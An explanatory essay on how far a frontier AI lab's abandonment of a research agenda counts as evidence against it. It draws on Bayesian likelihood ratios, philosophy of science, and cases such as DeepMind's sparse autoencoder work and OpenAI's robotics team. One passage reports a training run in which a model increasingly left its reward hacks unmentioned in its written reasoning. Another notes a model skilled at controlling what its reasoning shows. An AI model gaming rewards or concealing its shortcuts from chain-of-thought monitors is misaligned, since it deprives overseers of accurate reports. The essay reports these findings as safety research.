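# How much evidence a frontier AI lab gives against a research agenda by abandoning it

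## Frontier labs, research agendas and what outsiders can see

Much of the research on making advanced AI safe happens inside the companies that build it. These companies publish part of what they find, and they sometimes abandon a line of research. Outsiders then have to decide what to conclude from that, since the company may have learned that the idea does not work or may have wanted the staff for something else.

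In early 2025, a self-described outsider on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post, asked for a simple explanation of how much to change their mind about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after new papers cast doubt on them. An SAE is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units, each of which they hope stands for one concept. The outsider estimated that half of the work in the wider field used SAEs, and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. The replies were inconclusive. One person had hardly changed their mind, and another blamed the way the papers scored SAEs.

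Those papers at least contained experiments that readers could check. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced that it was cutting back its own SAE research, and this decision was harder to interpret. The team gave reasons and published some of the supporting results, but such decisions also depend on things that labs seldom write down, such as how much staff time the work takes and what else those people could be doing.

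### Labs, agendas and abandonment

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. It overlaps heavily with technical AI safety, which Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly survey of the field, describes as work meant to keep future AI systems from having "large unintended negative effects on the world".

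A research agenda is a sustained line of work built on one idea about how a problem can be solved. Arb Research's survey covers dozens of them, most with a "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to lead to safer AI. Three examples:

- Chain-of-thought monitoring. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model reads that text to catch deception or cheating before it does harm.
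- Debate. AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, on the bet that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones.
- Sparse autoencoders. Researchers break a model's internal activity into units that each match one concept, then look among those units for signs of deception and other misbehaviour.

SAEs are one method in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer AI models, and news about the method is easily mistaken for news about the field. In the newsletter edition of *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". On the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that ran the article, the same sentence refers to DeepMind researchers deprioritising "work on sparse autoencoders". Someone who saw only the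 newsletter would conclude that a leading lab had given up on the whole field. But the DeepMind team's own list of next projects consisted of more interpretability work, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

From here on, "abandonment" means a lab's decision to stop work on an agenda or cut it to a token effort. It isn't always clear that the lab as a whole made the decision. Arb Research warns against treating OpenAI as a single agent, and quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". Eight named researchers wrote the DeepMind announcement for their team. A choice by eight people who had long worked on SAEs is different evidence from an executive's budget cut, even if both reach the public as "DeepMind drops SAEs".

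### Five events that look alike

At least five different things can happen inside a lab that an outsider might describe as "they stopped working on it".

| What happens inside | What becomes of the research | What outsiders tend to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lab drops a method | It ends, at least for now | Sometimes an announcement with reasons; otherwise the papers stop |
| The method gets fewer people | It slows down | Fewer papers, shorter author lists, new goals in team updates |
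| The lab dissolves a team, and its members carry on elsewhere | It continues | News stories, new job titles, some departures |
| Product or model-building teams absorb the work | It continues, aimed at the next release | New reporting lines and titles; fewer papers, more passages in model documentation |
| The lab stops publishing the work | It continues, possibly faster | The papers stop |

Only the first row and near-total cuts in the second count as abandonment. But the number of publications can fall in any of the five cases, and this is the easiest change for outsiders to measure.

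Outsiders can see the change in DeepMind's agenda about as clearly as in any such case, because the team had stated its goals beforehand. In an earlier progress update, the Google DeepMind interpretability team named two main goals: scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In the March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". They qualified this heavily. The team would keep SAEs as a tool, could imagine returning to the research if someone found a tractable direction, and said outright that it was not committing to giving up on them. The team therefore abandoned one agenda, making SAEs good enough to transform interpretability, for a period it left open. It would be a stretch to say it abandoned more than that.

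A gradual shift is harder to see while it is going on. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), posted on 3 December 2026, describes one at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long put most of its effort into fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had moved substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that the company needs to investigate actual cases of misbehaviour. These reasons make other work more urgent, and they would hold even if the older agenda were going well. The shift was about a year old by the time the post appeared, and until then an outsider would have had to infer it from what the team published.

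Changes to teams get far more press than changes to methods, but they are weaker evidence about research. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that the responsibilities are now divided by subject among senior staff in existing teams, but there is disagreement about whether a team still exists. If outsiders can't settle even that, they are poorly placed to judge what the change implies about the team's methods.

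A team's name can also mislead outsiders into thinking that a lab has abandoned an alignment agenda. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved seven people to other teams and made their leader "chief futurist". OpenAI had set the team up to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so closing it is not evidence against any technical alignment method.

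When other parts of the company absorb the work, the clearest trace may be a job title. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research leader with the new title of "VP of Research and Safety". Outsiders can't tell from such a title whether the company is doing more safety research, less, or the same amount under another manager. Findings from absorbed work may still come out, but in places where people who track papers don't look. Lindsey's source for the claim that a recent Claude model solves more problems without writing out its reasoning is a numbered subsection deep in a system card, the long document that a lab publishes alongside a new model.

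Outsiders have the least evidence about unpublished work. Arb Research uses only public information and says that its survey is therefore off "by some additional unknown factor". Its entry for OpenAI lists several safety teams, but no public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment, a former team. A lab that states no agenda can drop one without outsiders knowing, so abandonment is hard to notice at OpenAI. Outsiders could spot the change at DeepMind because they had a stated goal to compare it with.

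People lean on departures as evidence because they are public and easy to count. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety systems and of ethics among those who had recently left, but also the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the departures were not confined to safety research. A researcher's exit also need not reflect on the research. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. Neither side attributed the firings to a failed method. Departures are sometimes useful because people who leave may describe what they had been doing. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that two of them worked on chain-of-thought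 monitorability, and that one had been looking for the cause of its decline in OpenAI's newest models. An outsider can learn from this that the lab had skilled people working on the problem until shortly before the firings, which a count of departures would not show.

### Evidential weight

Evidential weight is how far an observation should move a reasonable person's belief in a stated claim. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability a person gives the claim before the observation is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior.

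Suppose an outsider thinks an agenda has a 50% chance of working, and suppose labs are twice as likely to drop an agenda that doesn't work as one that does. The likelihood ratio is then 2 against a dropped agenda. For example, if 50 of 100 such agendas work, labs might drop 20 of those 50 and 40 of the 50 that don't work. Of the 60 dropped agendas, 20 work, so an outsider who hears that a lab has dropped one of them should lower the probability that it works from 50% to 20/60, or about 33%.

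The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that the agenda fails start at 1 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives 2 to 1, or a one-in-three chance that it works. With a ratio of 10, that chance would fall to about 9%. With a ratio of 1, it would stay at 50%, however dramatic the news. Only the ratio between the two rates of abandonment matters, so if labs dropped 5 of the working agendas and 10 of the others, the chance would still be 33%.

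The LessWrong exchange fits this scheme fairly well. The outsider's remark about talented people was a prior. The reply that blamed the scoring method was about the likelihood ratio. If the scores would have looked bad whether or not SAEs capture something real, bad scores should not change anyone's view much.

The five look-alike events matter because an outsider sees only a trace, such as a headline, a new title or a gap in the publication list, and the ratio has to be calculated for that trace. A gap in publications is likely if a method has failed, but also if it works so well that the lab has built it into a product and wants to keep the details from competitors. If labs go quiet about their successes more often than about their failures, the ratio falls below 1 and silence becomes weak evidence in the agenda's favour. A signed announcement that gives reasons is much less ambiguous.

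### Two readings

On one reading, abandonment reveals private evidence. The lab has unpublished results and has tried to make the method work on its own largest models. If people with that knowledge and a stake in the method's success give up on it, the method has probably failed. Hendrycks and Hiscott open their article with the DeepMind decision and argue that society should "scale down the resources" it puts into mechanistic interpretability. On the rival reading, labs often stop projects for reasons other than a finding about whether the agenda works, such as a reorganisation, a product deadline, a key person leaving or a more urgent problem. On that view the ratio is close to 1, and outsiders should barely change their beliefs. Many people partly accept both readings. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, whose author admits to little direct experience of the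 field, cites the DeepMind decision as a sign that interpretability is harder than people expect, but adds in the same paragraph that "pivots are normal and should be expected".

How people interpret a lab's decision to abandon a research agenda affects researchers, funders and policymakers. A doctoral student picking a topic commits several years to it, and if advanced AI is coming soon, the field has time for only a few changes of direction. Funders face the same choice with more money at stake, and they cannot simply follow the frontier labs, because the labs do not all agree. A month after the DeepMind announcement, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. Policymakers have to judge whether tools for inspecting a model's internals will be reliable enough to base a safety rule on,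 and few of them can assess the experiments themselves.

Outsiders who read too little into a lab's exit may spend years on something that insiders already know to be hopeless. But if outsiders read too much into it, they may all leave at once, leaving nobody to find out whether the problem could be fixed. Smith and colleagues recognized this second risk when they announced their own exit. They said it was "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues" and that they would be excited to see others make progress on the flaws they had found.

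## Which claims the end of an agenda bears on

People who say that an abandoned agenda "failed" can mean quite different things. Take debate, which rests on the bet that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. If a lab dropped it, "debate failed" could mean any of these:

- The idea is false. Skilled debaters can defend lies as convincingly as truths.
- The method is unworkable. True claims do have an advantage, but nobody can set up the debates so that a judge benefits from it.
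- The work is too slow. Some version will succeed in ten years, and the lab needs one in three.
- The lab has a better use for its people. Debate would succeed in time, but the lab's next researcher would achieve more on another problem.

Each claim more or less implies the one below it. If the idea is false, no version of the method will work, so none will work in time, and the lab should probably send its next researcher elsewhere, though showing that an idea is false can be worth a researcher's time. The lower claims don't imply the higher ones. A lab can have a better use for its people even if the idea is true and the method would work in time.

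A lab that stops an agenda is deciding where its staff should work, so stopping is direct evidence only for the claim about staffing. The other claims affect the decision by giving the lab a reason to move its staff, but many other things can also give it a reason to do so.

As a hypothetical example, suppose labs are working on 100 agendas, and in 70 cases the lab has a better use for its people. Of those 70 agendas, 40 are also too slow. Of those 40, 20 use an unworkable method, and 10 of those 20 rest on a false idea. Labs judge imperfectly, so they drop 80% of the 70 agendas they should drop and 10% of the other 30, or 59 in total.

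| Claim | Share of all 100 agendas | Share of the 59 dropped | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The idea is false | 10% | 14% | 1.4 |
| The method is unworkable | 20% | 27% | 1.5 |
| The work is too slow | 40% | 54% | 1.8 |
| The lab has a better use for its people | 70% | 95% | 8 |

An outsider who hears that a lab has dropped one of these agendas can be nearly certain that the lab had a better use for its people, but should only slightly raise the probability that the idea is false, because labs also drop many agendas with true ideas that lose the competition for staff. The small differences between the top three rows are less robust. If labs dropped all ten agendas with false ideas instead of eight, the ratio for a false idea would rise to about 1.8, roughly level with the two rows below it but still far below the last row.

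A lab's explanation can further narrow which claims the end of an agenda bears on. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, said it was not committing to giving up on SAEs, so it wasn't claiming that the method is unworkable.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have long discussed the closely related question of when scientists should work on a theory they don't yet have good grounds to believe. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026), an introduction to the debate, quotes Laudan's remark that the theories scientists pursue are often "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". No new theory could get started without such pursuit, because most of the evidence for a theory comes from research on it.

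The reverse case, in which scientists stop pursuing a theory they fully accept, matters more for abandoned research. Fischer borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles: David Hilbert's work on invariants, a topic in algebra, ended a research programme by solving a long-standing problem. Laudan also listed rejecting a theory as a separate stance, as Duerr and Fischer (2025) note in *Rationally warranted promise*. So an outsider who sees a lab stop learns that the lab changed what it pursues, but not whether anyone there changed their mind about the idea.

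Laudan also proposed a rule for choosing what to pursue: it is always rational to work on a research tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals. John Dalton's atomic theory, for example, at first had much less support than the established account of chemical reactions, but it gave chemists a programme of measuring atomic weights. If labs follow something like Laudan's rule, a lab's exit from an agenda means that a rival agenda was solving problems faster, though the abandoned one may have been solving them too.

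Fischer describes several problems with the rule, and two of them apply to exits. First, past speed may not predict future speed. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but that is little evidence of what a more powerful collider would find. Second, speed depends on how many people are working. Once a large lab leaves, an agenda will slow down for that reason alone, so outsiders who treat the slowdown as confirmation that the lab was right count its decision twice.

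### Worth pursuing for whom

Whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on who would be doing it. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer hold that it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X helps achieve the goals Z. Y can be one scientist, a research centre or a whole community, and Z must be goals that Y actually has.

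In their example, which could easily describe a lab, a research centre is considering several theories. Judged one at a time, the first and third are the most promising, and the second is a little behind. But the third would use up the entire budget, while the centre can afford the first and second together. It may then be rational for the centre to fund the first and second and turn down the third, even though the third is more promising than the second. This decision is not evidence against the third theory, and the wider community might still want somebody to work on it.

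The cost-benefit version of the same thought, as Fischer presents it, is a subtraction:

worth of pursuing a project = expected gain in knowledge − cost

Fischer stresses that nobody can calculate this precisely, partly because knowledge and effort don't come in the same units. The formula is still useful for thinking about exits. A project can stop being worthwhile because people expect less from it or because it requires more resources, and only the first reason has much to do with whether the idea works. What researchers give up to work on a project also depends on where they work. A frontier lab researcher could have spent the time on other work with the lab's largest models, while a doctoral student at a university gives up something quite different.

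Even a fall in the expected gain need not be evidence against the idea. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, discusses the discovery that bacteria cause many peptic ulcers. In 1980 the evidence favoured the view that excess acid caused them, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren worked on the bacterial theory anyway, and eventually won a Nobel prize for it. Fleisher argues that this was rational by the standards of good inquiry, because a theory can have features that favour working on it without making it much more likely to be true. Testability is one such feature. Most testable theories are false, but scientists learn something from a test whatever the result.

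If a lab's reasons for starting work on an idea need not be evidence for the idea, losing those reasons need not be evidence against it. For example, the lab may have run all the informative experiments it could afford.

Jamie Shaw is more sceptical about predicting which research will succeed. Fischer reports that Shaw looked at studies comparing reviewers' scores for papers and research proposals with later success, such as citations. Shaw took them to show that the scores predict success to some degree for up to five years, but not in the long term. Shaw concludes that for research without an external deadline, all proposals are equally good bets, and that choosing by merit is feasible only for urgent work such as a vaccine in a pandemic. Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines of its own. If physicists stop building colliders, young physicists will have nothing to train on,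 and the field may lose the ability to resume building them.

If Shaw is right about prediction, a lab's decision to abandon a method is better evidence about how the method will do in the next few years than about whether it could ever work. But a team that has spent years on a method knows much more about it than a reviewer reading a proposal, so the studies probably understate how far ahead a lab can predict.

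### When to give up

None of this settles how long scientists should persist with an idea that is doing badly. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos saw science as a competition between research programmes, each with a core of central ideas and a surrounding layer of assumptions that scientists can adjust. A programme is progressing if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the fact. Lakatos held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as the scientist doesn't deny its poor record. Ideas sometimes succeed after a sponsor drops them. Pfizer, for example, gave up on GLP-1, the hormone behind today's weight-loss drugs, before those drugs succeeded.

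On this view, one lab can rationally leave an agenda and another rationally stay after seeing the same disappointing results. A lab's exit therefore doesn't show that those who stay are making a mistake. Outsiders would do better to look at the agenda's record. The agenda is in decent shape, regardless of who has left, if each new version of a method achieves something earlier versions could not. If new versions only repair the faults of the previous one, the agenda is in trouble, and those who stay ought to admit it.

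Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that a standard with no time limit lets scientists always wait a little longer, so whatever they do counts as rational. Adding a time limit doesn't help much, because any limit is arbitrary and the programme might recover just after it expires. Lakatos replied that journals could refuse to publish people who persist and foundations could refuse to fund them. But editors and foundations would then face the same problem of deciding when to give up on a programme.

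A lab that abandons an agenda has in effect set a time limit on it, and that limit may come from the lab's plans rather than from the evidence. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, now favours work likely to help within about 18 months, which rules out an agenda that needs five years, however sound it is. How much an exit counts against an agenda therefore depends partly on how long the lab was prepared to wait. Someone who can work on the agenda for ten years can mostly ignore an exit made to meet an 18-month deadline, but an exit after a decade of good funding would be much harder to dismiss.

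### OpenAI's robotics team

OpenAI's work on robots is a useful test, even though it was not alignment research, because the person who closed the team explained his reasons at length and the company later returned to robotics. In October 2019 the team showed a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube, having learned largely through reinforcement learning (trial and error) in simulation. The best version succeeded about 20% to 60% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. A year later OpenAI dropped the work. Outsiders learned of this only in 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, mentioned it on a podcast.

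In the transcript of Weights & Biases' *What could make AI conscious?*, Zaremba names data as the main obstacle in robotics. Language models first learn from huge amounts of existing text, and robots had nothing comparable. He thought powerful video models might help, but they would need far more computing power and might be too big to run in real time. Robotics had several such problems at once, and he preferred fields with one or two. He thought closing the team was best for a company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. He said a robotics company would have continued: "I actually quite strongly believe in the approach that robotics took".

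OpenAI told VentureBeat that other approaches were bringing faster progress, a reason very close to Laudan's rule. VentureBeat suggested that money may also have mattered, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun selling access to its language models.

The closure was therefore strong evidence that OpenAI had a better use for its people. ChatGPT, which came out of the language-model work two years later, suggests that the company was right. Given the number of obstacles, the closure was also decent evidence that robotics was too slow for OpenAI's purposes.

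The closure's implications for the method are less clear. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data that its systems generated themselves, and Zaremba had lost confidence in that. But when the host asked how he would run a robotics company, he said he would hire plenty of people to operate robots, collect a million recorded movements and train a model on them. He still recommended a version of the method, so the closure was hardly any evidence against the central idea that robots can learn general skills from data. Zaremba may have wanted to speak well of his old team, which is a reason to give his stated belief somewhat less weight, but OpenAI's later behaviour is consistent with it.

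*OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that by June 2024 OpenAI was hiring engineers to train models for its partners' robots. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* describes later job listings, in which the stated aim was general-purpose robots that could help push progress towards AGI. In 2020 the company had treated robots as a detour on the way to AGI.

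Zaremba had named two things that might unlock robotics, large-scale data collection and powerful video models, and the new effort drew on both. From February 2025 OpenAI built up a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people collected robot data in three shifts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). The robotics team grew out of a research programme that also absorbed the makers of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. OpenAI's return to robotics supports Zaremba's diagnosis of what was missing, but it doesn't vindicate the original method, because the new team worked differently. It is also a single case, which people remember because the lab came back.

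In November 2026 OpenAI dissolved the stand-alone team again and moved its researchers into the main research group. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the company says that its general-purpose models can now control robots directly and that the change will speed up the work. Shao also mentions pressure to cut costs before a possible stock-market listing. The technical reason has some support from an Nvidia study, in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 74.8% of simulated manipulation tasks, against 51.0% for specialised robotics models. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, doubts that this will carry over to factories, where robots can't wait for answers from a distant data centre.

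If OpenAI's account is right, the work continues elsewhere in the company, so this second closure isn't an abandonment. It bears on the narrower claim that a separate team building models only for robots is no longer the best use of OpenAI's researchers. Both closures produced nearly the same headline, but OpenAI said it closed the first team because robotics had too little data to keep up with its other research, and the second because that other research had become good enough to run the robots.

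## The argument that labs drop agendas because of private evidence

Zaremba explained at length why OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Most agendas end with less explanation, and outsiders have to guess what the lab knew. People who take the end of an agenda as a sign of failure are usually relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The lab has evidence about the agenda that outsiders lack, from unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and failed experiments it never published.
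2. Its decision responds to that evidence.
3. It would have gained by continuing if the work had been succeeding.
4. Outsiders have not since obtained the evidence in some other way.

If all four hold, the decision should make outsiders less confident in the agenda. If some hold only in part, outsiders' confidence should fall less, and if any is completely false, it should hardly fall.

### What labs know that outsiders don't

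Labs run far more experiments than outsiders could infer from their released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, only about 10% of it on the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training runs also made up a small share of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (about 23%) and Z.ai (about 12%). OpenAI's budget has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI, the research group that published these estimates, reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, though that also covers serving customers.

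These figures show that OpenAI could have a lot of private evidence, but they don't show that it has any evidence about a particular alignment agenda. Epoch AI does not know exactly how OpenAI separates research from training in its accounts, or how much of the spending goes to alignment.

In October 2026, Google published a more specific result about chain-of-thought monitoring, which depends on models writing down what they are really doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a retrospective analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google's researchers counted reward hacks, cases where the model got a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose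 from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, although signs of hacking in its solutions had become more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before.

Google had a record of this run before outsiders knew about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning. If Google had followed the same policy without publishing the result, outsiders would have seen Google decline to use an obvious training method and could only have guessed why.

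Denain and Wu list several ways private knowledge leaks, including publications, rumours, training on a leading model's output and simply learning that something is possible. If a lot leaked, companies behind the frontier could skip many experiments and put a larger share of their research computing into final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence is inconclusive. Even if a lot does leak, most of these routes are more likely to reveal what works than what fails, because rivals can study a successful model but usually have nothing to study from a failed experiment.

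The lab may also never have looked for the evidence, which is a more awkward problem for the first premise. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. People didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. Early access to a model helps only researchers who think of the right test, so the premise is strongest for agendas that a lab's staff have worked on for years and weakest for ones the lab drops after a brief trial.

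### Whether the decision follows the evidence

The main support for premise 2 is that the people who decide whether to drop an agenda have usually run the experiments themselves or get reports from those who did. Labs also have a reason to use these results, since skilled researchers are scarce and ignoring the results would waste their time. A reorganisation can end a successful agenda as easily as a failing one, but the premise only requires evidence to be one of the causes. Even when a budget cut forces a lab to drop something, the results can affect which agenda it drops.

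Premise 3 is that success would have been worth something to the lab. A working alignment method could let a company release more capable models with less risk, and would improve its reputation with customers and regulators. But much of the benefit of alignment research goes to everyone. If one lab publishes a method that works, the others can copy it, so each has some reason to leave the work to somebody else. That reason is weaker when a lab must adapt the method to its own models, since it can't wait for a rival to do this. A lab that drops a monitoring tool shortly before it could have used it therefore gives up something valuable, while a lab that drops basic research on how networks represent concepts may lose very little, even if the research was going well.

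### Sunk costs and admissions of failure

Abandoning an agenda is stronger evidence against it when the lab had reasons to continue. People often persist with a project because they have already put so much money and time into it, although in theory this shouldn't affect the decision because they can't get either back. A public promise also makes stopping more embarrassing.

Suppose a lab that has invested little drops an agenda once it thinks the chance of success is below 40%. Another lab has spent five years on the same agenda and said publicly that it would work, so it continues until its estimate falls below 15%. If both stop because of their results, outsiders can infer that the second lab's estimate is much lower than the first's. By the same reasoning, they learn little from a heavily committed lab's decision to continue.

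This reasoning requires that whoever stops the work also loses something by stopping it. A new manager who made none of the original promises may find it easy to end an agenda. The reasoning also requires that the lab promised something. Cheng notes that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which publicly sets out some of the company's highest-priority goals, has no goal for alignment, so dropping an alignment agenda would not break a commitment in that document. A lab can also abandon an expensive project because it has found a much better one, as OpenAI did with robotics.

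An admission of failure is more credible than a claim of success, because a lab that wants its method to look good has a motive to exaggerate successes but little motive to invent a failure. American courts use the same logic when they exempt certain statements that harm the speaker's own interests from the ban on hearsay. A reasonable person would be unlikely to make such a statement unless they believed it.

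How far this applies to a lab depends on what the lab admits and what it loses by admitting it. A lab that says it has more urgent work has not admitted that a method failed, and a lab with bad results may prefer to give that explanation. Some admissions also serve the lab's interests. Google's result on silent reward hacks is unflattering because it shows a Google training run making a model less open, but it also supports Google's policy on written reasoning. An admission would be most credible from a team that reports its own method's failure, gains nothing by doing so and has to find other work as a result.

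### What outsiders already know

Premise 4 fails if the lab publishes all its results, because outsiders who know the results learn nothing more about the method from the lab's decision to act on them. Labs sometimes publish results when they announce that they are dropping an agenda, and outsiders can repeat some of the experiments, so this is a serious objection to giving the decision any weight of its own.

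Researchers know things that seldom get into a paper, such as how many fixes they tried and whether the problems got easier over time. A lab may also hold back results. Its decision to drop an agenda can therefore add to the published evidence, though it should add much less than if the lab had published nothing.

### Whether evidence of evidence is evidence

An outsider who hears only that a lab has stopped work on an agenda has, at best, evidence that the lab has evidence against it. The philosopher Richard Feldman argued in 2007 that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim, or "evidence of evidence is evidence". He was discussing religious disagreement, where a theist and an atheist may each have a private insight and know that the other has one too. In that case, neither can favour their own insight just because it is theirs.

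Fitelson (2011) gives a counterexample to the principle in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Someone draws a card at random from a standard pack, and John knows which card it is. Jim learns only that the card is black.

- The chance that John knows the card to be the ace of spades rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26.
- If John knows this, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace.
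- The chance that the card is an ace was 4 in 52 and is now 2 in 26, which is the same.

Jim therefore has evidence that John has evidence for an ace, but no evidence that the card is an ace. Learning that the card is black makes the ace of spades and the ace of clubs more likely, but it also rules out the two red aces, so the probability of an ace stays the same.

Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, reply that Jim has evidence only for one particular piece of evidence. John would have conclusive evidence of an ace if he had seen any of the four, and the chance of that is still 1 in 13. They hold that the principle should be about evidence that there is some true evidence for the claim, whatever it is and whoever has it. Fitelson's card example is not a counterexample to that version, but they found another exception. If Jim learns both that there is evidence that it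 rained here a million years ago and that it did not rain, he has no reason to believe that it rained, even though he knows the evidence exists.

Under their repair, evidence that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim as long as it isn't also a defeater, something that cancels the support which the existence of that evidence would otherwise give. A lab's announcement could contain a defeater. If a lab said that it had stopped because of bad test results, but added that a software bug had produced them, outsiders would have no reason to think worse of the method.

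McCutcheon uses a lottery in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* to show that the repaired principle is still false. A machine draws one of five balls, v, w, x, y or z, with chances of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 in 8. The claim is that the ball is v or w, which is 25% likely. Jim then learns that the ball is w, x or y. Their combined chance was 4 in 8, and w accounts for 1 of the 4, so the claim is still 25% likely.

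Here "evidence for the claim" means a true statement that would make the claim at least two-thirds likely. Such a statement exists only if the ball is v, w or x. What Jim has learned raises the chance of that from 3 in 8 to 1 in 2, so it is evidence that there is evidence. It isn't a defeater, because given what he has learned, if such a statement exists, the ball must be w or x, which makes the claim 50% likely. Jim has therefore met Tal and Comesaña's condition without gaining any evidence for the claim.

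The lottery is artificial, but it means that their condition can't guarantee the result. A stricter one from Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, can. Applied to a lab, it has three parts:

- The decision to stop makes it more likely that the lab has strong evidence against the agenda.
- If the lab has such evidence, the agenda is more likely to fail.
- Once outsiders know whether the lab has such evidence, the decision itself doesn't count in the agenda's favour.

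The third part of the argument is the most doubtful. Suppose a lab works on 100 agendas, of which 50 succeed and 50 fail. It drops 20 of the failures because it has strong evidence against them. It also stops research on 20 of the successes because the methods are finished, like Hilbert's work on invariants. When outsiders hear that the lab has stopped work on an agenda, they should raise their estimate of the chance that it has strong evidence against that agenda from 20% to 50%. But half of the 40 agendas it stopped are failures, the same share as among all 100, so the decision to stop is not evidence of failure.

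Now suppose the lab has finished none of its agendas. It drops the same 20 failing agendas, and it also drops one in five of the remaining 80 in a reorganisation that doesn't depend on results. That removes 6 more that fail and 10 that work. Of the 36 dropped agendas, 26 fail, or 72%. Dropping an agenda is still evidence against it, but weaker evidence than it would be without the reorganisation.

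A lab's decision therefore meets Roche's condition if its other reasons for stopping are no more likely to apply to agendas that work than to agendas that don't. This allows for random disruption but rules out stopping agendas because they succeeded. Tal and Comesaña point out that the condition is stricter than necessary. If the lab in the first example had finished 10 methods instead of 20, two-thirds of the agendas it stopped would be failures, and the decision would still count against an agenda. The likelihood ratio only has to be above 1. Roche's condition is still useful because outsiders can sometimes judge whether it holds even when they can't estimate that ratio.

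How much weight outsiders should give the lab's evidence also depends on how it relates to the evidence they already have. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that people should defer to someone who has all of their evidence and more, if both reason from evidence in the same way. If each side knows something the other doesn't, deferring can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a detective, Melina, has good evidence that Lefty committed a crime and knows that Lefty and the chief of police are having a secret affair. When a colleague who worked with the chief reports evidence against another suspect, Melina doesn't change her mind, because she would expect such evidence to appear even if Lefty were guilty.

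Lab researchers have usually read the public work on their agenda and seen their own results too, so outsiders often have good reason to defer to them on whether a method works on large models. But labs and outsiders may reason differently. Eder and Brössel observe that patients often know more than their doctors about an injury, and doctors still trust their own judgement of what it means. Similarly, an academic could accept that a lab has seen more results and still reject its conclusion, for example because the lab gives up on any method that won't help with its next model.

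### When a competitor does nothing

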